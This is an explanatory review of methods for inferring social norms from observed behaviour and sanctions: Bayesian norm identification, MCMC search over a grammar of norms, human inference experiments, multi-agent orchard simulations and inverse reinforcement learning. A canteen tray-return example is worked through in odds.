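Because the learner works with odds, the candidate norms don't have to exclude one another. This is useful because several norms can hold at once, and two differently worded norms can be equivalent. For example, if only two roads lead out of a village, forbidding one is equivalent to requiring the other. The drawback is that the learner evaluates each norm as if it were the only one, and Cranefield and colleagues leave evaluating whole sets of norms to future work.

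### The comparison on a 35-node graph

To test the method, Cranefield and colleagues simulated journeys on a random graph with 35 nodes. The candidate norms required or forbade visits to particular nodes, and some applied only under a condition. Seven norms were in force. Someone noticed and sanctioned about 98% of violations, and unjustified punishments followed 1% of steps.

The scores measure the learners' behaviour, since differently worded norms can have the same effect. Precision is the percentage of plans a learner would carry out under its inferred norms that comply with the true norms. Recall is the percentage of plans complying with the true norms that the learner would allow itself, so a learner that forbids itself almost everything has low recall. The table gives precision and then recall after 20 observations.

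| Choices that ignore the norms | Bayesian | Rule mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The 2016 paper calls the percentages in the first column probabilities of violation, but the actual violation rates are lower because agents who ignore a norm may still comply by chance. The Bayesian learner does fairly well even in the last row, where every agent ignores the norms when choosing a route. It must be inferring the norms from sanctions there, because the agents' choices no longer carry any information about them.

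The Bayesian method easily outperforms the other two, but the table doesn't confirm the usual explanation of why they fail. Plan recognition scores zero when only 1% of choices ignore the norms, although it should do best when nearly everyone complies. Rule mining gets worse as violations and sanctions become more common, although it should improve. Cranefield and colleagues attribute both failures to inferring too many norms. When 30% of choices ignored the norms, plan recognition had inferred about 25 norms after 20 observations and rule mining about 16, and together these norms ruled out nearly every plan that was actually allowed. But the Bayesian learner had inferred about 18, more than rule mining, so it matters which norms a learner infers as well as how many. The Bayesian learner also had some help in limiting its total, because it kept only a set number of the highest-ranked candidates.

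The paper cautions that its true norms are written in the language of its own method, which can express things the rival methods can't, so the methods may differ in what they can detect. It argues that the comparison is still valid because the scores measure behaviour, not the wording of norms. That answers only part of the problem, because a learner that can't express a norm will often fail to behave as the norm requires. The graph may have put plan recognition at a further disadvantage. In a later paper, Cranefield and Dhiman noted that the graph was actually a tree, which has only one direct route between any two points. Travellers would have had few alternatives to avoid, and plan recognition learns from avoided alternatives.

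The Bayesian scores are also less impressive than the comparison with the zeros suggests. At 1%, precision was 63 after one observation and 65 after 20, while recall rose from 43 to 96. Further observations mostly helped the learner identify plans it didn't need to avoid, and about a third of the plans it would have carried out still broke a norm. It also isn't entirely clear how much sanctions helped. The paper reports that sanctions raised precision and lowered recall in the experiment at 30%, but it concludes that they substantially improve recall.

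### The canteen in odds

The newcomer to the canteen can apply the same method. One hypothesis is that a norm requires diners to return their trays, and the other is that there is no norm. Assume for now that an unconstrained diner is equally likely to return a tray or leave it. As with the hats in Hart's church, the chance of a returned tray under the norm is then c + (1 − c)/2, or (1 + c)/2, and the chance of a tray left behind is (1 − c)/2. Without a norm, both are 1/2. Each returned tray therefore multiplies the odds by 1 + c, and each tray left behind multiplies them by 1 − c. For all 100 meals, the factor is

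(1 + c)⁶⁴ × (1 − c)³⁶

The rebukes provide a separate factor. Suppose that a violation earns a justified rebuke with probability 0.25 and that unjustified rebukes occur with probability 0.01. If the norm exists, the chance of a rebuke after someone leaves a tray is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575, compared with 0.01 if it doesn't. Each of the nine rebukes therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 25.75. Each of the 27 trays left without comment multiplies them by 0.75, because silence after a violation is less likely if the norm exists. Returned trays make no difference, because silence after a returned tray is equally likely under both hypotheses. The combined factor is 25.75⁹ × 0.75²⁷, or about 2 × 10⁹ in favour of the norm.

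| Assumed compliance rate | Actions alone | Actions and rebukes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 53 to 1 for | 10¹¹ to 1 for |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 for | 6 × 10⁹ to 1 for |
| 0.9 | 10¹⁸ to 1 against | 7 × 10⁸ to 1 against |

The same 100 meals can thus support the norm slightly or count overwhelmingly against it, depending on the compliance rate that the newcomer assumes. If people let the norm guide them 90% of the time, there should be about five abandoned trays in 100 meals, but the canteen had 36. On that assumption, the evidence counts against the norm even with nine rebukes. The data are evidence against the combination of a norm and high compliance, so a newcomer who had fixed a high compliance rate in advance would wrongly reject the norm.

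### Estimating the compliance rate as well

Treating the compliance rate as another unknown is safer. The newcomer can consider every rate from 0 to 1, calculate the factor for each, and average the factors, weighting each by how plausible its rate seemed beforehand. If all rates seemed equally plausible, the actions favour a norm by about 13 to 1. The best-fitting rate, 0.28, gives the 53 to 1 in the table. The average is lower because it includes rates that fit badly, which reduces the support a norm gains from being compatible with a wide range of behaviour.

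Joint estimation has a limit, because a norm with a compliance rate of zero predicts the same actions as no norm. The lower the compliance rates the newcomer considers, the less they can use actions to distinguish a norm from no norm.

The assumption about unconstrained behaviour matters just as much. The newcomer has only assumed that diners would return half their trays if there were no norm. If they would return only 20%, the actions favour a norm by about 5 × 10¹⁹ to 1 at a compliance rate of 0.5. If diners like a tidy table and would return 64% of their trays anyway, a norm isn't needed to explain the returns. A compliance rate of 0.28 produces a 64% return rate if unconstrained diners return half their trays, but so does a compliance rate of 0.55 if they return 20%. Watching more meals won't show the newcomer which is right, but visiting a similar canteen that has no such norm might,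 and so might watching people who think they are alone.

Rebukes help because the likelihood of a sanction depends on whether an action was a violation, not on how often people comply. The newcomer can see that only diners who leave their trays get told off, even without knowing the compliance rate.

### When one person's acts are not independent

All these figures come from multiplying 100 likelihoods, which treats each meal as independent evidence. But only 12 people ate those meals, and each person's meals resemble one another. A diner who has returned 13 trays will probably return the fourteenth, so the newcomer learns little from the fourteenth.

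The opposite extreme is to treat each diner as a single observation, based on what they usually do. Four diners then count as returning their trays and eight as leaving them. At a compliance rate of 0.5, the factor is 1.5⁴ × 0.5⁸, or about 50 to 1 against the norm, whereas counting each meal separately gave 2.7 to 1 in favour. This is the same disagreement as the one between the frequency rule and the majority rule. Bayes' rule doesn't remove it, because the learner still has to decide what counts as an independent observation.

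A better model without a norm would give each diner a habitual rate of returning trays, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. A particular sequence of 14 returns and one tray left then has probability 1/240, compared with 1/32,768 if the diner tossed a coin at every meal. Over all 12 diners, the habit model fits about 6 × 10⁸ times better than the coin model, though neither includes a norm. Odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of a norm are tiny by comparison. A fair comparison must allow for personal habits under both hypotheses, which requires a model that separates what individuals want from what the group expects of them.

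The rebukes have the same problem. Under the error term u, unjustified punishments fall at random across all the meals, so nine rebukes that were all aimed at diners who left a tray would be very unlikely without a norm. But one irritable regular who hates abandoned trays would produce the same pattern in a canteen with no norm. If the newcomer thinks there is even a 1% chance that such a person is there, the rebukes can favour the norm by at most about 100 to 1, however many there are. Most of the factor of 2 × 10⁹ comes from assuming that rebukes are independent.

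The newcomer could therefore learn more from noting who gave each rebuke than from waiting for a tenth. Nine rebukes from nine people would restore much of the original factor. Other people's reactions would also help. If bystanders nod, or a diner apologises and goes back for the tray, that is evidence that the standard is shared. As a step in this direction, Cranefield and colleagues suggest weighting sanctions by how trustworthy the agents involved are, so that sanctions from a punisher who keeps picking on well-behaved agents count for less.

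### Searching a grammar of norms

The 2016 method can only evaluate norms that someone has listed in advance, and the list for the 35-node graph had 1,932 entries. Real norms have conditions and exceptions, which can be combined in endless ways. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes the need for a list by generating candidates from a grammar.

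The grammar is a set of rules for building norms out of parts, with a probability attached to each choice. The first choice is whether there is any norm, and "no norm" has a probability of 0.5. Otherwise the rules produce an obligation or a prohibition, perhaps with a permission that makes an exception to it, and fill in the details. Each norm's prior is the product of the probabilities of the choices that produce it. Long and specific norms involve more choices, so they have lower priors and require stronger evidence.

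Since the grammar can generate infinitely many norms, the learner explores them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a kind of random walk.

1. It generates a starting norm at random.
2. It picks one part of the current norm and replaces it with a newly generated part.
3. It compares the new norm with the old one by prior and likelihood, with a correction for how easily each could have led to the other. It moves to the new norm if that comes out ahead, and otherwise moves only with a probability that depends on how far behind it is.
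4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.

If the walk is long enough, the share of time it spends at each norm approaches that norm's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also reduced the chance of moving to norms that explained the observations no better than "no norm" did, so that the learner would spend less time on norms irrelevant to the task.

Cranefield and Dhiman's main test used a simulated robot arm that cleared coloured blocks from part of a table and put each in one of three zones. The likelihood was the same mixture of norm-guided and unconstrained choice as in 2016, and they gave the learner the true proportion of non-normative behaviour. Under the true norm, after a red block went into zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, but it could always put square blocks in zone 3. They increased the share of non-normative behaviour from 0 to 55% in steps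 of five points, with three trials at each level and ten random walks of 4,800 steps in each trial.

When non-normative behaviour was no more than about 25%, the norm with the highest posterior was the true one or an equivalent. Above that level, "no norm" sometimes had a higher posterior than the true norm. (The results report the first such cases at 25% itself, but the conclusion counts 25% as a success.) "No norm" really was the better explanation given those observations and the grammar's priors, so the search did not fail. The true norm is long, so its prior is very low, and it only makes a difference when the robot puts a red block in zone 1 and has another block still to move. When the robot violates the norm on too many of those few occasions, the evidence can't make up for the low prior.

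The norm that the walks visited most often still produced good behaviour, with precision of 77% to 98% and recall of 88% to 98%, even at levels where some trials never found the true norm. But these figures make the method look better than it is, because a norm that rarely applies is easy to obey by accident. If only one of the five blocks were red, a robot that placed every block at random would still comply at least 82% of the time.

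Cranefield and Dhiman also reported that the random walks didn't converge. The usual check compares several walks with different starting points, using a statistic that should fall towards 1 as the walks come to agree. On average it rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they examined longer stretches of the walks. The time the walks spend at each norm is therefore an unreliable estimate of its posterior, and a learner shouldn't use it to decide how confident to be. The learner can still calculate prior times likelihood exactly for every norm the walks visited and choose the norm with the highest result, so the procedure works as a search, although the walks may have missed a better norm.

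All these robot results come from a single true norm. A prohibition, a shorter obligation or one with more conditions might be easier or harder to find. The search also came close to the original method on the 2016 graph. With 1% non-normative behaviour, precision was 68 and recall 90. At 30%, it was around 7% worse than the original on precision and 5% worse on recall. These results suggest that searching the larger space of norms reduces accuracy only slightly, at least when the true norms are simple enough to list.

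### Later work

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still includes the 2016 method in its review of norm identification, alongside plan recognition and a scheme based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a learner leave part of its belief uncommitted when the evidence is thin. Other Bayesian work examines what people give up to comply. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), agents treat behaviour that doesn't seem to benefit the person doing it as a sign of a norm, and revise their beliefs about which norms best explain what the whole group does. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* also models agents who pursue their own desires within shared norms.

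Much of the newest work tests whether language models can infer norms without a purpose-built likelihood. *NormGym* offers nearly ideal conditions for the older methods, because a red cross immediately and visibly marks any agent that breaks the norm. The language models tested there sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they made little use of sanctions on other agents.

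## Separating shared norms from individual desires

A diner who returns 14 trays out of 15 may be following a norm or may just like a tidy table. Watching other diners might show which, because desires vary from person to person, whereas a norm applies across the group. If many people do something that few of them would choose for its own sake, a norm is the more likely explanation. Watching the same diner for another month won't help, because we would expect more returned trays in either case.

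### Costly acts by different people

How strongly a single act suggests a norm depends on how much effort the act takes. Suppose a newcomer to a canteen starts with a probability of 0.5 that it has a norm of returning trays. If the rack is beside the exit, perhaps 90% of diners would return their trays with the norm and 60% without it. Seeing one diner return a tray then raises the probability of the norm to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60. If the rack is at the far end of a long hall, the figures might be 70% and 10%, and the same observation raises the probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875. Fewer people comply when the walk is long, but each returned tray is better evidence of a norm because hardly anyone would make the walk without one.

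A violation, by contrast, is stronger evidence against a norm when complying would have been easy. An abandoned tray lowers the probability of the norm to 0.20 if the rack is beside the exit, but only to 0.25 if the rack is at the end of the hall, because a tired diner who accepts the norm might still avoid the longer walk.

To separate the norm from individual desires, the newcomer has to explain why 10% of diners return their trays even without a norm. Suppose one diner in ten enjoys returning trays and always does it. The other nine never do it without a norm, but six of them always do it when there is one. This gives the 70% return rate with a norm and the 10% rate without one. Seeing one diner return a tray raises the probability of the norm from 0.5 to 0.875, and the probability that this diner enjoys returning trays from 0.1 to 0.25. If the newcomer then learns that the diner enjoys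 it, the enjoyment is enough to explain the act, so the probability of the norm falls back to 0.5, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

On these assumptions, the evidence from one diner who returns a tray on five different days favours the norm by 7 to 1, the same as after the first day. The evidence from five diners who return one tray each favours it by 7⁵ to 1, or 16,807 to 1.

Whether the evidence favours a norm still depends on the compliance rate. If each of the canteen's 12 regulars again counts once, four as returning trays and eight as leaving them, and 70% of diners would return trays under the norm, the factor is 7⁴ × (1/3)⁸, or about 2.7 to 1 against the norm. But if a norm would move only a third of the diners who don't enjoy the task, the share of returners under the norm falls to 40%, and the same counts favour the norm by about 10 to 1.

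The argument also depends on people's desires varying independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the canteen charges a deposit that the newcomer hasn't noticed, and that everybody returns their trays to get it back. The five diners' behaviour then favours a norm by only about 4 to 1. A desire that everyone shares can produce the same behaviour as a norm, so the newcomer should look for deposits, prices and other common incentives before inferring a norm.

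### How people make the inference

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, tested whether ordinary people reason like this. They gave 200 American participants two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper on a city street, and Darcy can either ask Avery to pick it up or say nothing.

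They compared three accounts of how people think norms, desires and actions are connected.

- In the joint effect model, a norm and a desire both influence the action, but the norm doesn't change the desire. Tan and Ong liken this to Kant's distinction between duty and desire.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm influences the action only by changing what the person wants, which fits Hume's view that only desires move people to act.
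- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what the person wants and also influences the action directly.

They added a model with no norms and a model with no desires, to see whether either factor was enough.

Each model needs numbers, such as how likely Bailey is to return the tray if there is a norm and Bailey doesn't want to return it. Tan and Ong took these numbers from some participants. They then used each model to predict the judgements of about 50 others, who rated how likely the norm and the desires were given what the characters did. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with those judgements.

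| Model | Trays | Littering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.858 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 | 0.423 |

In both stories, a violation lowered participants' belief in the norm, and a rebuke from the onlooker raised it again. So people combine evidence from an action with evidence from another person's reaction to it. The sanction likelihoods of Cranefield and colleagues also allow this.

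The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is based on a handful of averaged judgements, and a high correlation shows only that predictions and judgements rise and fall together, not that they agree in level. The model without norms did exactly as well on trays as the fully connected model. Only the littering story clearly supports including both norms and desires.

The two stories also favoured different models. The joint effect and desire mediation models made the best predictions about trays, even though Tan and Ong's separate checks contradicted an assumption of each. In both stories, participants thought that a norm would change what people wanted, which contradicts the joint effect model. They also thought that a norm would change what people did even if their desires were the same, which contradicts the desire mediation model.

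Tan and Ong suggest that littering distinguishes the models better because a prohibition tends to conflict with what people want. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 50% of people would like to drop their paper if there were no norm and 30% if there were one. Those who would like to drop it do so 80% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, and a norm halves both rates. Starting from 0.5, a learner who sees someone litter should lower the probability of the norm to 0.26. A learner who assumes that norms work only through desires would lower it only to 0.41, because a strong wish to litter seems to explain the act. A learner who assumes that norms don't affect desires, and that 40% of people would like to litter either way, would lower it to 0.33. In the experiment, too, the desire mediation model overestimated the norm most after a violation, followed by the joint effect model.

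For trays, Tan and Ong attribute the unclear result to how much participants' ratings differed. Some participants gave norms more influence than others did, and some may have had a different causal model. Averaging over participants who differ in these ways can hide which model any of them uses. The fully connected model scores highest on average across the two stories, but only by 0.008 over the joint effect model. The direct checks on the assumptions are better evidence for the fully connected model.

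The experiment left out the part of the idea that matters most for a newcomer. Each story had one actor and one onlooker, so nobody saw several strangers perform the same burdensome act. Many participants were also sure of the norm before anyone in the story acted, so seeing compliance could do little to strengthen their belief. Tan and Ong recommend an unfamiliar setting instead. *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, a more recent study, measures inferences about both group members' desires and norms. It considers whether people infer the norm from those desires or infer the two independently.

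### Norm-augmented Markov games

Tan later worked with Ninell Oldenburg on software agents that make the same separation. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* starts from a Markov game, in which several agents act step by step in a changing environment. Each agent collects its own rewards, which represent its individual desires. Oldenburg and Tan add norms that apply to all the agents.

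A norm here is a function that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 otherwise. A prohibition names an action and a result that the action must not have, such as stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, a cleaner has 20 steps to clean it.

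Each norm v also has a violation cost C(v), which represents how much an agent minds breaking it. An agent who is unsure which norms exist weights each cost by the probability of the norm:

adjusted reward = own reward − Σ P(v) × C(v) × v(history)

Agents plan ahead to collect as much of this reward as they can. Planning for every obligation that might arise would take too long, so they normally consider only rewards and prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, they pursue its goal, then return to collecting rewards. If several obligations are waiting, agents fulfil them in the order they arose.

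A learner watches the others and updates each candidate norm separately:

P(v | action) ∝ P(action | v) × P(v), with P(action | v) ∝ exp(Q(action, v))

Here Q(action, v) is the total reward the other agent can expect after taking the action if v is the only norm. Agents are more likely to choose an action with a higher Q, but they sometimes choose a worse one, so a single violation never rules out a norm.

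An agent's self-interest affects how strongly its behavior supports a norm. In a simplified case, suppose an apple worth 1 lies in another agent's territory, and the candidate norm imposes a penalty of 1 for entering. Without the norm, an agent choosing between gaining 1 and gaining 0 takes the apple 73% of the time. With the norm, the penalty cancels the gain, and the agent takes the apple 50% of the time. Leaving the apple alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.50/0.27, or 1.86, while taking it multiplies them by 0.68. Staying out of a territory with no apple multiplies them by only 1.46. In the experiments, every candidate norm starts at a probability of 0.05 and the learner accepts it at 0.95, so the odds must rise by a factor of 361. To reach that, the learner would have to see agents leave ten apples alone, or stay out of an empty territory 16 times.

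This calculation can separate norms from desires only because the learner is given the others' desires. Everybody in the simulation wants apples, and the learner uses the correct rewards when it plans on their behalf. A newcomer to a real group has to estimate both the norms and the desires.

An agent that has estimated the norms can act on them in two ways. With a threshold, it complies with every norm whose probability is at least 0.95 and ignores the rest. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, complies with those for several steps, and then draws again. A threshold makes behaviour steadier, while sampling leads agents to try out norms they are unsure of, which gives other agents behaviour to observe.

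### Four experiments in an orchard

Oldenburg and Tan ran their experiments in a simulated orchard, with 13 runs per condition. Apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some duties apply only to agents with a certain look.

The first experiment put one learner among three experienced agents who followed five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). The learner considered 68 candidate norms and watched for 300 steps. It acquired most of the five norms in that time, whereas Oldenburg and Tan cite methods without explicit rules that need millions of steps. (Language models in *NormGym* hardly improved their beliefs from watching others comply.) In the table below, precision is the share of accepted norms that were in force, and recall is the share of the five norms that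 the learner accepted. Both scores count norms, unlike those of Cranefield and colleagues, which count plans.

| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the learner had accepted roughly 13 norms, of which about four were real and nine were spurious. Longer observation helped it find real norms but also led it to accept more spurious ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision ended at 0.06 and recall at 0.57, which again works out to about nine spurious norms per run. The learner seems to accept a similar number of spurious norms however many norms the group has.

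Some of these errors are harmless. If a cleaner must clean the river when it is 30% dirty, then a cleaner must also clean it at 40%, and the list of candidates contains six such weaker versions of the real duty. The learner accepts them because it evaluates each norm as if it were the only one, ignoring that the real norm already explains the same behaviour. Obeying them requires no extra work. Other errors could do harm. In some runs the learner inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, which would stop the agents from reaching the river when it most needs cleaning.

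The farmer's duty to pay the cleaner posed the opposite problem. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in it was still only about 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaner to hand over the apples, and they often failed. An average of 0.4 can include some runs in which the learner was nearly certain of the duty and others in which it had dismissed it. Oldenburg and Tan report that the learner often inferred that no such norm existed.

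The second experiment measured how the norms affected the agents' combined reward and the apple fields. With all five norms in force, the combined reward kept rising and few fields dried out, whereas the fields dried out rapidly without any norms. The duty to clean the river helped much more than the prohibitions on picking apples where few were left, because the prohibitions also stopped agents from eating. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, so this result is more about the effects of the norms than about learning.

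In the third experiment, six agents had limited lifespans, and a newcomer with a low belief in every norm replaced each agent that died. Three of the original six knew the norms at the outset. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps, and the population eventually forgot all of them.

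Part of the reason is that a newcomer could learn a prohibition from all five others, but the duties of its own role from only one. Sampling probably made this worse, because agents redrew their norms every ten steps and abandoned any unfinished duty they didn't redraw. An agent with 80% confidence in a duty that takes 30 steps must draw it three times in a row, which happens only about half the time. The others then see fewer completed duties, lose confidence, and complete fewer themselves. So the duties may have disappeared because of how the agents acted on their beliefs, even if the learning rule was sound.

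In the fourth experiment, three learners began with no norms at all. By trying out norms and watching each other, they came to agree on some, without any sanctions. A few were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean a dirty river. Many were pointless. A ban on moving while facing east emerged in about six of the 13 runs, and the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty in about eight. (The published table gives these as 0.46% and 0.61%, but they only make sense as shares of 13 runs.)

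Oldenburg and Tan attribute the pointless norms to the violation costs, which make agents follow a norm regardless of its purpose. The learning rule probably contributed too. Each learner assumes that the others already know the norms, so when one agent tries something, the rest treat it as expert behavior. With three novices and no expert, a random experiment can become a norm that they all follow.

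### Failed attempts and accidental regularities

The farmer's unpaid wages and the imaginary ban on moving illustrate two different errors. In the first, the learner sees that a norm wasn't fulfilled and infers that it doesn't exist. In the second, the learner sees that something never happens and infers that somebody forbids it.

To avoid the first error, the learner should estimate separately how often people try to comply and how often they succeed. Suppose farmers try to pay on 80% of occasions but catch the cleaner only one time in ten, so that 8% of occasions end in payment, compared with 1% if there were no norm. A learner sees two payments in 20 occasions. If it assumes that every attempt succeeds, the evidence is about 5 × 10⁸ to 1 against the norm. If it accounts for the low success rate, the same evidence is about 17 to 1 in favour. It can do better still by counting attempts as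 well as payments, because a farmer who runs after a cleaner with apples and never catches up has still given good evidence of the duty.

The second error comes partly from how Oldenburg and Tan formally define the learner's prior, as a belief about which rules all the agents will comply with at a high enough rate. This makes a norm a kind of regularity, and nobody breaks the rule "nobody moves when the river is more than 55% dirty" if the river never gets that dirty. As with other people's food in the canteen, the learner should count only the occasions when somebody could have broken the rule.

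Shared norms are easier to separate from individual desires when those desires vary, because people who want different things test different parts of what a group allows. Robotics researchers use this variation to learn safety constraints from demonstrations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) gives the example of drivers who have different routes and tastes but follow the same driving rules.

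Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, tested the benefit of varied tasks with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls at a penalty, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from demonstrations that avoided them. It knew each demonstrator's goal, and when a demonstrator passed up a rewarding shortcut, it treated that shortcut as probably forbidden. From demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. From demonstrations of all ten tasks together, it recovered approximately the right maze.

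Kim and colleagues also tried learning a separate set of walls from each of the ten tasks and then combining the results, by averaging or by taking the maximum, but neither method worked. For norms, this suggests that a learner should pool observations of different people before inferring the norms they share. If it infers norms from each person separately and then takes a vote, the vote will include personal habits that it mistook for norms.

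Variety has to be of the right kind, though. Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain of recovering a constraint only by observing demonstrators whom the constraint actually holds back, and as many sufficiently different ones as there are combinations of situation and action. No canteen could provide that many. But they also show that a learner who has seen enough tasks can behave acceptably on average in new tasks of the same sort, without knowing the whole constraint. A newcomer to the canteen doesn't need to know whether a norm forbids something that nobody there ever wants to do.

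When the demonstrators' desires are unknown, the learner can try to estimate them together with the constraints. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, did this on a small grid with two kinds of traveller. One liked walking on grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The learner received 20 unlabelled paths. It repeatedly sorted them by apparent preference, re-estimated each preference, and then marked an unvisited square as forbidden if that made all the paths sufficiently more probable. It found the water, but it also marked dry squares that neither kind of traveller had any reason to visit.

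Distinguishing the two preferences made surprisingly little difference. Over 50 repetitions, the learner that allowed for two preferences among travellers had an average precision of 0.87 and recall of 0.96, while one that assumed a single preference had 0.86 and 0.94. These gaps are small compared with the variation between repetitions. The method beat two earlier ones by a wide margin, but the single-preference version had almost the same error rate, so the advantage seems to come from something other than separating the preferences. Two preferences may be too few to show much benefit, whereas Kim and colleagues had ten goals.

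Neither kind of traveller ever stepped in the water. Shah and colleagues consider only unvisited squares as possible constraints, so a single step into the water would have permanently ruled out a true one. They acknowledge that the method can't handle rules people occasionally break, such as speed limits, which means it can't infer most social norms.

### Is there one shared set of norms?

All of this assumes that the norm is the same for everyone. A shared norm can still apply only to certain roles, such as those shown on the agents' faces in the orchard. The assumption fails when people have different norms and nothing visible marks the difference.

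A learner that never questions the assumption can become very confident of something false. In the long hall, 70% of diners return their trays if they have the norm and 10% if they don't. Suppose that half of the diners belong to a circle that has the norm and the other half have never had it. About 40% of trays then come back. If the newcomer compares only "everyone has the norm" with "nobody does", seeing four of ten diners return their trays favours the shared norm by 3.3 to 1, and seeing 40 of 100 do so favours it by about 150,000 to 1. Yet a simple return rate of 40% would fit the hundred diners hundreds of millions of times better than either hypothesis. The newcomer never finds this out, because it compares the two hypotheses only with each other.

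One way to check whether a group shares its norms is to learn them from half of the members and use them to predict how the other half behaves. If the norms are shared, the predictions should be about as accurate for the second half as for the first, after allowing for differences in desire and opportunity. The canteen with 12 regulars fails this check badly. A newcomer who had watched only the four frequent diners would expect the other eight to return nearly all of their trays, but they return 20%.

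The eight occasional diners may share the norm of returning trays and seldom follow it, so their behavior alone doesn't prove that they have a norm of their own. The diners' stated views help to distinguish these two cases. Nine of the 12 say that diners should return their trays. Only four of the 12 are frequent diners, so at least five of the eight occasional diners endorse a standard that they usually break.

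## Inverse reinforcement learning when some demonstrators break the norm

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much of a given reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead estimates the rewards or constraints that best explain the behaviour of demonstrators, the group members whose actions serve as data. It describes everyone in terms of what they want, which is hard to do for a diner who says that people should return their trays and then leaves hers on the table. Most IRL methods also assume that the demonstrators are good at the task, but in a group that keeps its norms only some of the time, part of the data comes from people doing what the norm forbids.

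### The noisily rational choice model

Even experts don't always pick the best option, so IRL needs a model of choice that allows for mistakes. The usual one is the rule that Oldenburg and Tan's orchard agents followed, with an added constant β. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), summing over all available actions b

Q(a) is again the total reward expected after action a, and β measures how consistently people choose the better option. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call β the rationality constant. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. The orchard agents had β = 1.

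With two options, the log-odds of choosing one over the other (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) equal β times the difference in their values. If returning a tray is worth 1 more than leaving it, a diner with β = 1 returns it 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 returns it 95% of the time.

The same formula works for a whole path, such as a walk across a park, if the total reward along the path replaces Q. This version is called maximum-entropy IRL because it assumes as little as possible about people's choices beyond the averages the learner has observed.

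### Why pooled data produce a weak preference

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of a path, such as its length or the number of trays left behind. Write φ(ξ) for the features of path ξ and w for the weights, with β absorbed into w. The log-likelihood of N observed paths is then

L(w) = Σ w·φ(ξᵢ) − N × log Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible paths. To find the best weights, the learner looks for the point where the slope of L is zero. The slope is the total of the observed features minus N times the average that the model predicts. At the best weights, therefore, the model's average features equal the group's average features. Who did what has dropped out of the calculation.

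Suppose half the diners in a canteen always return their trays and the other half do so half the time, as everyone would without a norm. Diners then return 75% of trays overall, so the log-odds of returning a tray are ln 3, or about 1.10. Pooled IRL assigns every diner this same mild preference for returning trays. It predicts that each diner leaves a tray on the table one time in four, but no diner leaves trays at that rate. An agent that adopted this reward would usually leave its tray whenever it could gain more than 1.10 by doing so, even though half the diners treat returning trays as obligatory.

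Pooled IRL does no better in the canteen with 12 regulars. It fits a return rate of 64% to everyone, although none of the 12 has a rate close to that.

### Inferring constraints instead of rewards

A prohibition may be easier to represent as a limit on what people can do than as a reward. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a simple reward, such as one for walking a short distance, and a map without the prohibitions. The learner then searches for the constraints that best explain why people didn't behave as that reward predicts.

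For a set of constraints C, the likelihood of the observed paths is

P(paths | C) = Π exp(R(ξᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ if every path obeys C, and 0 otherwise

where R(ξᵢ) is the reward along path ξᵢ and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over the paths that C still allows. Forbidding something shrinks Z(C), which makes the remaining paths more probable. If 40% of people would take a shortcut in the absence of any norm, forbidding it multiplies the probability of every other route by 1/0.6, or 1.67. Twenty walkers who all go the long way round then favour the prohibition by about 27,000 to 1.

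The learner builds up its list of constraints one at a time.

1. It uses the choice model to predict which paths people would take without constraints.
2. For each place, action or other feature, it calculates the share of those paths that would include it at least once.
3. It discards every candidate that appears in any demonstration.
4. It forbids the remaining candidate with the largest share.
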